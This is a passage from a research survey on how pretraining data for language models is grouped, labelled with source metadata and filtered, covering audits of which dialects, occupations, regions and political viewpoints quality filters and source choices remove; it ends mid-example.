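Weighting methods usually take the groups of text as given and adjust only the weights. The groups are mostly sources such as "Common Crawl" or "books", which Chen and colleagues argue are often too coarse. They suggest that a useful group should contain similar texts and differ clearly from the other groups. Common Crawl doesn't meet the first requirement, because it contains nearly every kind of writing. Even a single web host often doesn't meet it, because its pages vary widely in quality.

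The survey's main evidence is an experiment comparing mixing by source with mixing by topic. A language model labelled clusters of similar documents and merged the labels into 12 topics, such as science, health and entertainment. A classifier then assigned every document to a topic. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens, choosing the weights by RegMix or by temperature. A uniform mixture averaged 43.5% accuracy across nine tests.

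| How the weights were chosen | Groups by source | Groups by topic |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Temperature | 43.8% | 44.7% |

Topics did better with both methods, but by less than one percentage point. The best result, 45.2%, came from giving more weight to science, relationships and health. When the researchers increased only science, accuracy on the three general-knowledge tests rose from 54.5% to 58.1%, while accuracy on the four common-sense tests did not change. Science was also the most common topic in the general-knowledge tests, so topics may have done better partly because they make it easier to match the training text to the tests.

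NVIDIA's *CLIMB* also groups text by content, using automatic clustering without source labels. In one comparison, its mixture averaged 60.4% on a set of tests, compared with 59.4% for RegMix and 57.9% for a random mixture.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, question whether any fixed grouping of training texts is right. They looked at gradients, the changes each text would cause to a model's parameters during training. Gradients for texts from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the web formed separate clusters early in training but later merged, which suggests that texts from different sources had come to affect the model in similar ways. But they plotted only the main directions of variation in a small model, so differences between sources may have remained in other directions.

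DoGraph groups texts by their gradients, regroups them as training proceeds, and chooses new weights each time. It averaged 37.9% on nine tests, compared with 35.4% for equal weights and 35.7% for RegMix. A method that adjusts weights according to the model's current errors reached 37.2%, so most of the gain did not require the new groups. The models had only a few hundred million parameters, and some of their scores were close to chance. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, every method scored between 49% and 51%.

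These studies suggest that grouping by content is slightly better than grouping by broad source. None tested finer source groups, such as individual publishers or sites with a similar record of accuracy, which would be more relevant to filtering by reputation.

### Putting the address in front of the text

A mixture weight changes how often a model trains on a source but does not identify the source to the model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) identified it by putting the host's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model used the address to help predict the text but was not trained to predict the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

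The main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters and text that Li and colleagues' classifier had already selected. The scores are averages over ten tests whose questions included no address.

| Training | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, after a further round of quality filtering | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Standard | 240 billion | 56.7 |

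MeCo matched standard training with 33% less text, and the addresses were free. The final stage without addresses was essential because a model that saw them throughout training came to depend on them, and scored only 50.3 when the test questions had none.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 8.5 of the 10 points MeCo gained in total, and the other eight improved by an average of only 0.2. The standard model's score on OpenBookQA also fluctuated by several points during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that chance changes the average by only about 0.1, but they repeated only the last tenth of a training run to get that estimate. The average gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 for models with 3 and 8 billion.

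Even so, other researchers have found a similar benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a different corpus, placing the full URL before each document. The average score rose from 46.7 to 47.7, and the models needed only 60 billion tokens to match models given 100 billion tokens of standard training. The URL result is an average over three runs, so luck is a less likely explanation.

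### Why labels help

The addresses apparently helped during training by marking which documents belonged together, not by identifying who published them. Gao and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the model recognising names such as Wikipedia and learning what to expect from them. They replaced each address with a random string, so that every page from one host had the same meaningless label. The score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses.

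Documents can also be grouped by topic. When a language model wrote a short topic label for each document, such as "technology leader biography", the score was 56.6. Writing the labels took about 1,500 GPU hours, nearly as much as training the model itself. The practical advantage of source labels is therefore that they require less computing.

Fan and colleagues compared more kinds of label:

| Label before each document | Score |
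|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Host only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3 |
| Quality score rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Five meaningless symbols, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Only the detailed labels helped. A full web address also partly describes content, because the part after the host often summarises the page, as when a news address includes the headline. Using the address and the detailed quality score together gave no lasting benefit over using either alone, which suggests they carry overlapping information.

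The last row is a reason not to read too much into small differences. The five symbols contained no information about the document, yet adding them produced a gain of 0.4 points. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the symbols varied with the quality of the text, so the model may have used them as working space for assessing quality itself. Some of the benefit of real labels may come from the same effect.

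Labels also changed what the models represented internally. Fan and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use only a language model's internal activity to identify which of 13 writers at the Guardian, a British newspaper, had written an article. The classifier did better with models trained with web addresses than with the standard model. Labeling text by host apparently also made the models more sensitive to individual writing styles.

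Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Higuchi and colleagues, based on artificial grammars, as evidence that the benefit also depends on the length of the prompt. One plausible reason is that a model trained with labels has to infer the source from the text when the label is missing, and a short prompt contains few clues.

### Choosing a source after training

A model trained with source labels can also respond to them when it generates text. Gao and colleagues had a standard model and their MeCo model, which was trained with source labels, generate 4,096 texts with and without en.wikipedia.org at the start. They then scored the results with a toxicity classifier. MeCo's output with the address was several times less toxic than the standard model's output without it. The address also made the standard model's output less toxic, but by less.

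Labels also affected accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com helped too. This steering must rely on the words in the address, because a model cannot have learned anything about a site that does not exist. Random strings would speed up training just as well, but a developer who used them would probably lose the ability to steer the model this way.

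A label can also indicate where a statement is true. The right answer to "When does the school year start?" depends on the country, but a model trained on news from many countries may give everyone the same answer. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news with the address, country and continent before each article. They asked each of 1,700 such questions twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both countries.

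| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels made models of both sizes somewhat better at matching facts to places, but increasing the size of the model helped much more. Even the better of the larger models failed to switch its answer on about three-quarters of the questions.

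### Text that imitates a source

A model without a label has to guess what kind of source it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the guess with a formula:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

The sum is over all possible sources. The last factor is the probability the model assigns to each source, which depends only on the text so far, so whoever writes that text can change it.

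Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a text being from Wikipedia and 50% to it being from Reddit. Someone then adds three sentences, each four times as likely to appear on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds in favor of Reddit become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, so its probability rises to 98%. If a joke comes next 40% of the time on Reddit and 1% of the time on Wikipedia, the probability of a joke rises from about 20% to 39%. Added text can also shift the odds toward Wikipedia, so a false claim written in the style of an encyclopedia can lead the model to continue as an encyclopedia would.

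If the model receives the source as a separate input, it doesn't have to infer the source, which removes the last factor. MeCo achieves this only partly. Its label is ordinary text at the start of the prompt, so anyone who controls the prompt can write a false one. After the final stage of training, the model also works without labels, and presumably infers the source again when there is none.

Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model with a separate channel for such information, which the model can read as it writes but the text cannot alter. The channel carries descriptions of what upcoming text will contain, not the names of sources. In their tests, the model was much harder to steer off course with hostile prompts than comparable models were. A smaller version was also much harder to steer than an ordinary model of the same size and training. The channel could in principle carry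 source labels too, but they did not try this.

### Whether models learn to distrust a source

Source labels would be a real alternative to filtering if a model learned to rely less on unreliable sources. It could then train on a propaganda site and learn what the site claims without adopting those claims. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for their results. The first, which is close to this idea, is that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, in effect setting its own mixture weights. The second is that labels only help the model organise what it learns, without ranking sources by quality.

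Their experiments do not show which of the two explanations is correct. Random labels would support either one, since a model could learn that a certain string precedes useful text without knowing what the string stands for. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with artificial data in which a special marker on knowledge-rich documents increased the amount of knowledge a model could memorise. That result favours the first explanation, but the documents differed in how much knowledge they contained, not in whether they were true.

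The results with 4chan and the trivia site show that a model can associate a label with a kind of writing and imitate it on request. Learning to give less weight to an unreliable site's claims would require more than this. Training rewards a model equally for predicting the next word of a false article and of a true one, so a label might help it predict what an unreliable site will say without making it give those claims less weight. MeCo's final stage adds uncertainty because it trains the model to answer without any label, and a false claim learned under one address could then appear in an answer that has no address. A direct test would plant the same false claims under a source that is usually right and a source that is usually wrong, and then question the model without naming either. Gao and colleagues measured general performance and toxicity but did not run such a test.

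## Audits of whose writing the filters remove

Training runs measure how a filter affects a model's test scores, but they don't show whose writing it removes. To find that out, several teams ran filters on texts whose authors they knew something about and compared how often each group's writing was kept. They used indirect evidence of authorship, such as a school's neighbourhood, a website's description of its owner, or the text's dialect.

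Other studies count how often filters remove texts that mention a group, which is different from how often they remove texts written by its members. For example, a journalist who writes about transgender people can be cisgender, and a transgender cook can run a recipe site that never mentions gender.

### Student newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested its own copy of GPT-3's quality filter on 910,000 student articles from 1,410 US high schools whose newspapers used the same website template. The paper matched 968 of the schools to public data about each school, its ZIP code and its county, then looked for features that predicted a newspaper's average score on the filter's scale of 0 to 100%.

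| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score, other features equal |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban, not entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public, not private | +1.5 points |

Each difference is small, but they add up. Compare an invented city school with 2,000 students, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, with a rural one that has 250 students, 20% graduates and $100,000 homes. Home values and student numbers each differ by three doublings, so the predicted gap in scores is

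0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 3 × 0.010 + 3 × 0.006 ≈ 0.14

or 14 points. All the features together explained only 14% of the variation among newspapers, so knowing a school's neighbourhood gives a poor prediction of its newspaper's score.

Some of the link with wealth and location may come from what students write about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, so it cannot show whether the filter favours certain subjects, certain ways of writing, or both. The data also describe neighbourhoods, not individual students, and schools that chose this website template are not a random sample.

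The researchers also compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). Given the sample sizes and p-value, the shares of the two groups passing any threshold differed by at most about 2 percentage points. A high score therefore did not indicate that an outlet was reliable. A source filter using the same ratings would have separated the groups perfectly, but only because the researchers labelled articles by outlet.

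The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays about travelling in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than amateur fan fiction.

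### Occupations and regions

*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of writers. It uses 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that have an "about" page, and pairs each "about" page with a random page from the same site. Software extracted the owner's occupation and location from the "about" page, and the researchers ran ten filters on the other page. Five are quality filters that compare a text with a trusted collection, one applies rules about length, repetition and symbols, and four identify English.

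Developers set different thresholds, so the team calculated which pages would remain if a developer kept only the highest-scoring 10%, and which would be removed if a developer cut only the lowest-scoring 10%. If occupation made no difference, every rate in this table would be about 10%.

| Trusted collection | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
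| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

These occupations match the subjects of the trusted collections. Reddit users share a lot of material about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on classical musicians. Topic predicted the quality scores better than region did, and better than whether a website belonged to a person or an organisation. People in more prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher on all five quality filters, but the relationship was weak.

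Every filter favoured individuals' websites over organisations', although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The rules about length and repetition, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Regional differences came mostly from the programs that identify English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Many of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to manufacturers, whose pages tend to score badly everywhere. But Asian websites still scored worst on all four programs when the researchers compared pages on similar topics. The programs sometimes misclassified product names, personal names and place names as another language. Other pages did contain two languages,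 such as an English text followed by a Chinese translation. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output.

The audit has several limitations. It includes only websites with an "about" page and pages that a language-detection program rated as more likely than not to be English, so it leaves out the writers whose English such programs are least able to detect. The location was correct for about 91% of the websites that were given one, but more than a third of websites had none. The researchers chose not to infer race or gender. They also tested each filter separately, although developers apply several in a row.

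### Dialect in open corpora

The best-known figures on dialect come from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, the cleaned 2019 crawl. C4's makers had removed every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The auditors rebuilt the corpus without this step and used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page.

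| Most likely dialect | Share of pages that the word blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, a dialect classifier assigned 97.8% of C4 to white-aligned English, 0.07% to African American English and 0.09% to Hispanic-aligned English. The classifier had learned from 60 million tweets matched with census data for the places they came from, so its categories reflect how people in certain areas wrote on Twitter. Dodge and colleagues did not guess the race of individual authors, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

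In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier to look for African American Language in 12 open corpora. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans. One of its features is the habitual "be", as in "He be driving", which describes something a person does regularly. The table shows some of their results.

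| Corpus | Share of documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, with little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline with the classifier that raised test scores the most, and very little of this dialect remains in it. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the dialect's share of it is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is the least certain, because the document counts printed beside it imply about 0.39%.

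Deas and colleagues conclude that the dialect is underrepresented in these corpora relative to its speakers' share of the US population. That comparison is rough, because the corpora include writers from other countries and many speakers of the dialect switch to mainstream English when they write. But the dialect makes up so little of the corpora that a more careful comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion.

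The team also asked three native speakers trained in linguistics to read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect less often as the classifier's confidence rose, from 45% of the texts it gave a probability of 50% to 60% down to 23% of those above 90%. Many of the classifier's mistakes were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. If these rates hold across C4, about 42% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of at least 50% contain the dialect.

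The annotators thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts that contained features of the dialect. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. At least 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 shared word sequences with hip hop lyrics. The annotators judged 29% of the examples inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24% stereotyping, but they agreed little or not at all on these two questions.

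The document counts in *Data Caricatures* imply that the blocklist removed about 37% of the C4 pages classified as African American Language, close to the earlier 42% from Dodge and colleagues. But if more than half of such pages are not in the dialect, both figures partly measure how often the blocklist removes song lyrics and spam. The blocklist did reduce the frequency of every grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues measured, which is better evidence that it removed the dialect itself.

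### Sixteen filters and one dialect

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 texts classified as African American Language and the same number classified as white mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to the African American Language texts.

Two problems weaken this result. The team used only texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, but the annotators had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts labeled African American in the test were not in the dialect. Those texts were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, and *AboutMe* found that nearly all the scoring filters it tested favor longer pages.

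The same doubt applies to the three filters that did not penalise the African American texts. Two of them were trained on Wikipedia, yet Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, expect filters that measure similarity to Wikipedia to preserve mainly Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. The subject of the texts could explain why these two filters did not penalise them. In *AboutMe*, the classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about music, and many of the texts that the dialect classifier mislabels are about musicians.

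A second test used text that was more reliably in the dialect, including transcripts of conversations with speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics. This test had no mainstream texts for comparison, so it shows which kinds of African American Language the filters favor but not whether they are biased against the dialect as a whole.

### Texts that mention a group

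The word blocklist for C4 also removed many texts about sexual orientation. Words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" were more likely to appear on removed pages than any other identity terms that Dodge and colleagues examined. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. When the team sorted 100,000 removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

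Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied four filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl: the word list that C4's makers used, a list of slurs, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. The list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%).

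The analysis covered only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages do not show how often the filters remove mentions of each group. Suppose the filters flag 100 sentences about one group, 77 of them because of the word list, and 400 about an equally large group, 194 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 77% of the first group's flagged sentences and 49% of the second's, but it removes more than twice as many sentences about the second group.

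Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. They often wanted to keep practical information, such as a description of how to examine a wart, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. They also wrote that removing some sentences would make a group less visible.

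The 88.5% figure is not an error rate for filtering the web, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are probably harder to judge than typical flagged text. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, but because they kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. They also judged single sentences, while developers usually remove whole pages, so a harmless sentence may have come from a page that the students would have removed.

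### Who writes the sources that developers trust

These audits test filters that examine the text itself. A source filter can also change whose writing a corpus contains, because different sources have different authors. Deas and colleagues suspect that the amount of African American Language in a corpus depends more on the choice of sources than on filters. Most of the filters they tested gave relatively high scores to transcripts of natural speech, but few websites publish such transcripts.

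Wikipedia is one of the sources developers most often add to a corpus on purpose, and Pew Research Center (2026) describes its editors as largely volunteers. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), the latest survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, found that 14% of editors worldwide identified as women and 5% as gender diverse. The true share of women may be higher, because The Signpost (2024), a newspaper about Wikipedia, found a somewhat more balanced ratio in another survey of readers and contributors. When the foundation first asked US editors about race, it found Black and Hispanic people "severely underrepresented", according to a report quoted in Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021).

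These surveys count editors, not how much each one writes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites studies showing that a small number of editors write most of Wikipedia and that editors are less likely to come from rural areas. If the most active editors differ from the rest, Wikipedia's text will reflect them more than the surveys do.

According to a summary in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that among US adults, 29% of men and 23% of women use Reddit, and that use is higher among college graduates than among people with no education beyond high school. If there are equal numbers of men and women, about 56% of users are men. The polling firm Morning Consult puts the share of men at 63% among people who use the site at least several times a week. Neither survey measures who wrote the posts, and some users may only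 read the site, but frequent users probably write and vote more than others do.

When a developer trains on Reddit posts, Reddit's users write the text, but under OpenAI's WebText rule they select pages they like, mostly written by other people. Who those users are still matters under that rule because their votes determine which subjects are included. They were less balanced by gender at the time of WebText than they are today, and 71% were men in 2016.

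The people who wrote the linked pages differ from the Reddit users who voted on them. In OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText, 1% of the domains supply 75% of the documents, and the ten largest domains are mainstream news sites such as the BBC and the Guardian. Racial minorities made up 17% of US newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37% of the population. A filter based on Reddit votes therefore reflects the demographics of newsrooms as well as those of Reddit's voters, even though it doesn't examine writing style.

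### How much of a source's profile reaches the corpus

The effect on the whole corpus depends on the mixture weights:

group's share of the corpus = k₁g₁ + k₂g₂ + … + kₙgₙ

Here kᵢ is again the weight of source i, and gᵢ is the share of its text that the group wrote. Suppose that women wrote 14% of Wikipedia's text and 40% (an invented figure) of everything else. Raising Wikipedia's weight from 1% to 5% lowers women's share of the corpus from 39.7% to 38.7%. If the corpus were only Wikipedia, their share would be 14%. Adding a trusted source to a broad crawl therefore changes the mix of authors only slightly, while restricting a corpus to a few trusted sources can change it drastically.

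A group's share of the authors also doesn't determine how much of the text is in its dialect. Wikipedia's editors write in the site's neutral style whatever dialect they speak, so recruiting more Black editors would probably broaden the topics it covers but add little African American Language. A developer who wants the dialect in the training data needs sources where people write in it.

Blocklists of websites can remove social networks and blogs, where people are most likely to write informally. The adult section of UT1, a blocklist from Toulouse, has about 3.7 million entries, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). It covers pornography sites and sites whose users may post adult material, including several social networks. Blogs have their own section, so a developer who applied every section would lose the listed blogs too. *An Expanded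 Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes dropping every page whose address appears in the adult section. Neither paper reports whose writing this removed.

### Two routes to the same loss

An invented example shows how source and content filters can both remove a dialect. A crawl has 10,000 pages, of which 500 are in the dialect:

| Kind of website | Pages | Pages in the dialect |
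|---|---|---|
| News and reference sites | 5,000 | 20 |
| Personal sites | 3,000 | 180 |
| Discussion platforms | 2,000 | 300 |

The source filter keeps all the news and reference sites and the best-connected third of the personal sites, and it drops the discussion platforms because they are on a blocklist. We assume the dialect is equally common on well-connected and obscure personal sites. The content filter ignores the website and keeps 62% of mainstream pages but only 22% of dialect pages, because its examples of good text contain hardly any of the dialect.

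| Filter | Pages left | Dialect pages left | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Source | 6,000 | 80 | 1.3% |
| Content | 6,000 | 110 | 1.8% |
| Both | 3,688 | 18 | 0.5% |

Both filters keep the same number of pages and remove most of the dialect pages, but an auditor who compared pages from the same website would find only the content filter's bias. The content filter keeps 62% of mainstream pages and 22% of dialect pages on every kind of site. The source filter treats mainstream and dialect pages from the same site identically, and its loss of dialect pages comes entirely from which sites it drops.

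The remedies for the two filters also differ. Adding dialect pages to the content filter's examples of good text could reduce its bias, but would not bring back any pages from the discussion platforms. Taking the platforms off the blocklist would let 300 more dialect pages reach the content filter, which would remove 234 of them if it were left unchanged.

### The shortage of audits of source filters

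Most published audits test content filters, and few test source filters directly. One reason is that a source filter needs a web address, which texts in collections with reliable information about authors often lack. An auditor can test a content filter on any text with a known author, such as an interview transcript or an exam essay.

Reddit votes selected the pages in OpenWebText, so comparing it with C4 gives a rough idea of how selecting pages by votes differs from filtering them by content. African American Language makes up 0.03% of OpenWebText, compared with 0.07% of C4 after the word blocklist and 0.11% before it. Choosing pages by votes may therefore exclude more of the dialect than a content filter known to be biased. But the two corpora also differ in their dates and cleaning rules, and the dialect classifier may make different mistakes on each. A proper test would compare the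 pages Reddit users voted for with other pages from the same period.

Geographic evidence is similarly indirect. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. But many websites rent servers abroad, so these figures are weak evidence of where the authors live. Ostendorff's finding that a crawl of central hosts reaches fewer top-level domains has the same weakness.

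*AboutMe* links millions of web addresses to their owners' occupations and locations, but all ten filters it tests use the page's text. Running a source filter, such as a blocklist or a centrality ranking, on the same addresses would show which occupations and regions that filter drops.

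## Which viewpoints remain in a corpus and what publisher opt-outs change

A writer's dialect or occupation reveals little about their politics, so audits of either cannot show which political views a corpus contains. Finding that out requires reading a sample of the text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to do this.

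### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The researchers chose three families of open models whose training data do not overlap. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Olmo 3 was trained mostly on Dolma 3, a broad mixture, and near the end on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more selective one. The researchers drew a uniform random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others. They excluded the code and mathematics sections and any non-English documents.

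Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its wording, the policies it favors and what it leaves out. If only one model found a leaning, its label was used. If the two found opposite leanings, one model's label took precedence.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
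| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, but about 95% of documents have no political leaning. Both sides write about the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

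"Left" and "right" here follow US party lines. For example, the instructions to the models list "death tax" as right-wing wording and "estate tax" as left-wing. An article supporting public health care might therefore count as left-leaning even if it comes from a country where every large party supports such care. The ratios don't show how far a corpus departs from public opinion, and Ceron and colleagues don't argue that the two sides should be equally represented.

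The classifier also makes mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It was correct for 83% of the articles it called left-leaning and 80% of those it called right-leaning. Because it misses a larger share of left-leaning articles, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

Neutral documents are a larger source of uncertainty. In the same test, the classifier gave a leaning to 14% of the neutral articles. The rate must be lower in Dolma 3, where it gave a leaning to only 6% of all documents, probably because most web pages are less political than news articles. But if it wrongly gave a leaning to even 2% of neutral documents, they would make up nearly a third of everything it counted as political. The classifier did better in a second test on 145 documents from Dolma, but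 all of them had a clear leaning, so the test could not measure how often it mislabels neutral documents. The paper's margin of error for Dolma 3, from 1.73 to 1.82, covers only sampling error.

### Reading an article or labelling its outlet

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most visited US news outlets. They classed an outlet as left-leaning if human readers had judged more of its articles left-leaning than right-leaning, which gave 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. In the three corpora that record web addresses, the left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, or about four to six for every document from a right-leaning outlet. Classifying documents in the same corpora by their text gave only 1.66 to 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

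The two methods cover different documents, since the outlet count includes only 94 news sites. But labelling by outlet also exaggerates the imbalance between left and right. Human readers judged 4,434 articles from these outlets and found 1,148 left-leaning, 627 right-leaning and 2,659 neutral, or 1.8 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one. If every outlet supplied the same number of articles, labelling them by outlet would give a ratio of 3.7. For example, an outlet with 30 neutral, 10 left-leaning and 7 right-leaning articles would count as left-leaning, and so would all 47 of its articles.

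The paper describes the outlet count as independent of the classifier, but it also describes restricting the count to documents that the classifier had marked as left-leaning or right-leaning. The count may therefore be a less independent check than the paper suggests.

An outlet's political label is informative about the slant of its average article. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, took a million articles from 48 outlets and counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans use unusually often in Congress. The balance of these phrases correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' political bias ratings from AllSides, a media-rating company. Each data point pooled a year of an outlet's articles, so the result is weak evidence about any single article. A developer who balanced a corpus by outlet would remove weather reports and football results along with partisan columns.

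### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues also measured opinions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed a given position, and the team calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

where the terms are numbers of documents. With 300 documents in favor and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. The team then put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the trained models, such as one about free childcare for all parents. They asked about each statement 2,160 times, in 72 wordings, and scored the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1.

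The stances expressed in the four pretraining corpora were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of corpora. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's political orientation and that models closely reflect their training data.

Eight issues is a small sample for such a conclusion. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia it was 0.66 with an interval that includes zero. The average of 0.88 covers seven pairs of model and dataset, but five of them are stages of Olmo 3, so the pairs are far from independent.

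The wording of the issues also raises the correlation. Four of them describe positions that the left usually supports, such as expanded welfare, and four describe positions that the right usually supports, such as restricted migration. Any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model will tend to have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the others. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

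| Issues | Stances in the corpus | Stances of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four positions of the left | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Four positions of the right | −0.6, −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.6, −0.2, −0.6, −0.2 |

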